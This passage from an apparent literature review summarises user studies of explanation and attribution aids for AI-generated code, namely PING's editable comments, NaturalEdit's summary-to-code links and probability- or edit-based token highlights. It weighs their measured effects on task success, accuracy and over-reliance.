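*Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (2025) measured whether programmers completed tasks. Its tool, PING, attaches comments to pieces of generated code, and a programmer can edit a comment to have the code regenerated. Twelve people, ten of them professional developers, each used PING, GitHub Copilot and a tool that generates programs step by step. They had up to 20 minutes per task:

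| Tool | Solved the task | Average time | Felt confident in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PING | 10 of 12 | 14.65 minutes | 7 of 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 of 12 | 16.37 minutes | 4 of 12 |
| Step-by-step tool | 3 of 12 | 19 minutes | 1 of 12 |

PING's advantage over Copilot is a difference of only two participants. It may also come from letting participants correct the code through the comments rather than from the comments' value as explanations. Most participants wrote no tests during the task and relied on the comments to inspect the code. This could be risky, because in a separate check of 385 of PING's comments, 16% contained wrong information and another 12% left something out.

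*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor with something close to the mapping that participants in the attribution surveys had asked for. When a developer moves the cursor over a phrase in a code summary, the editor highlights the matching code. In a study with 20 experienced developers, the tool improved their perceived understanding and sense of control. GPT-4.1 creates the links by reading the summary and code and listing the lines each phrase describes. A similar display could connect the sentences of a prompt to generated code. It would help a developer find the lines that implement, for example, a rule for empty lists, but it wouldn't show that the model wrote them because of that rule.

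*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) comes closest to attribution in form because it tested coloured highlights, but these marked tokens in the generated code, not in the prompt. One version marked tokens the model had given a low probability, and another marked tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. Participants had ten minutes to turn each completion into working code, and the researchers ran unit tests on the results. Average accuracy was 38.3% without highlights, 30.0% with the probability highlights and 50.0% with the edit highlights. The probability highlights also made no significant difference to the time taken.

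The probability highlights were faithful in the simple sense that they came directly from the model's probabilities, but accuracy was no higher with them than without them. The more helpful highlights predicted what a programmer would need to change rather than explaining the model. These results support measuring an attribution method's usefulness separately from its faithfulness, even when it does well in deletion tests.

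Highlights may also encourage people to rely on them too much. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were incorrect. On one task in the experiment with highlighted code, everyone who finished in time without highlights got it right, compared with 50% of those with edit highlights and 33% of those with probability highlights. Each condition had only about ten people, and fewer finished, so this difference could be chance. But people with edit highlights had the best average accuracy across all the tasks, so highlights that help on average may still do harm on a particular task.
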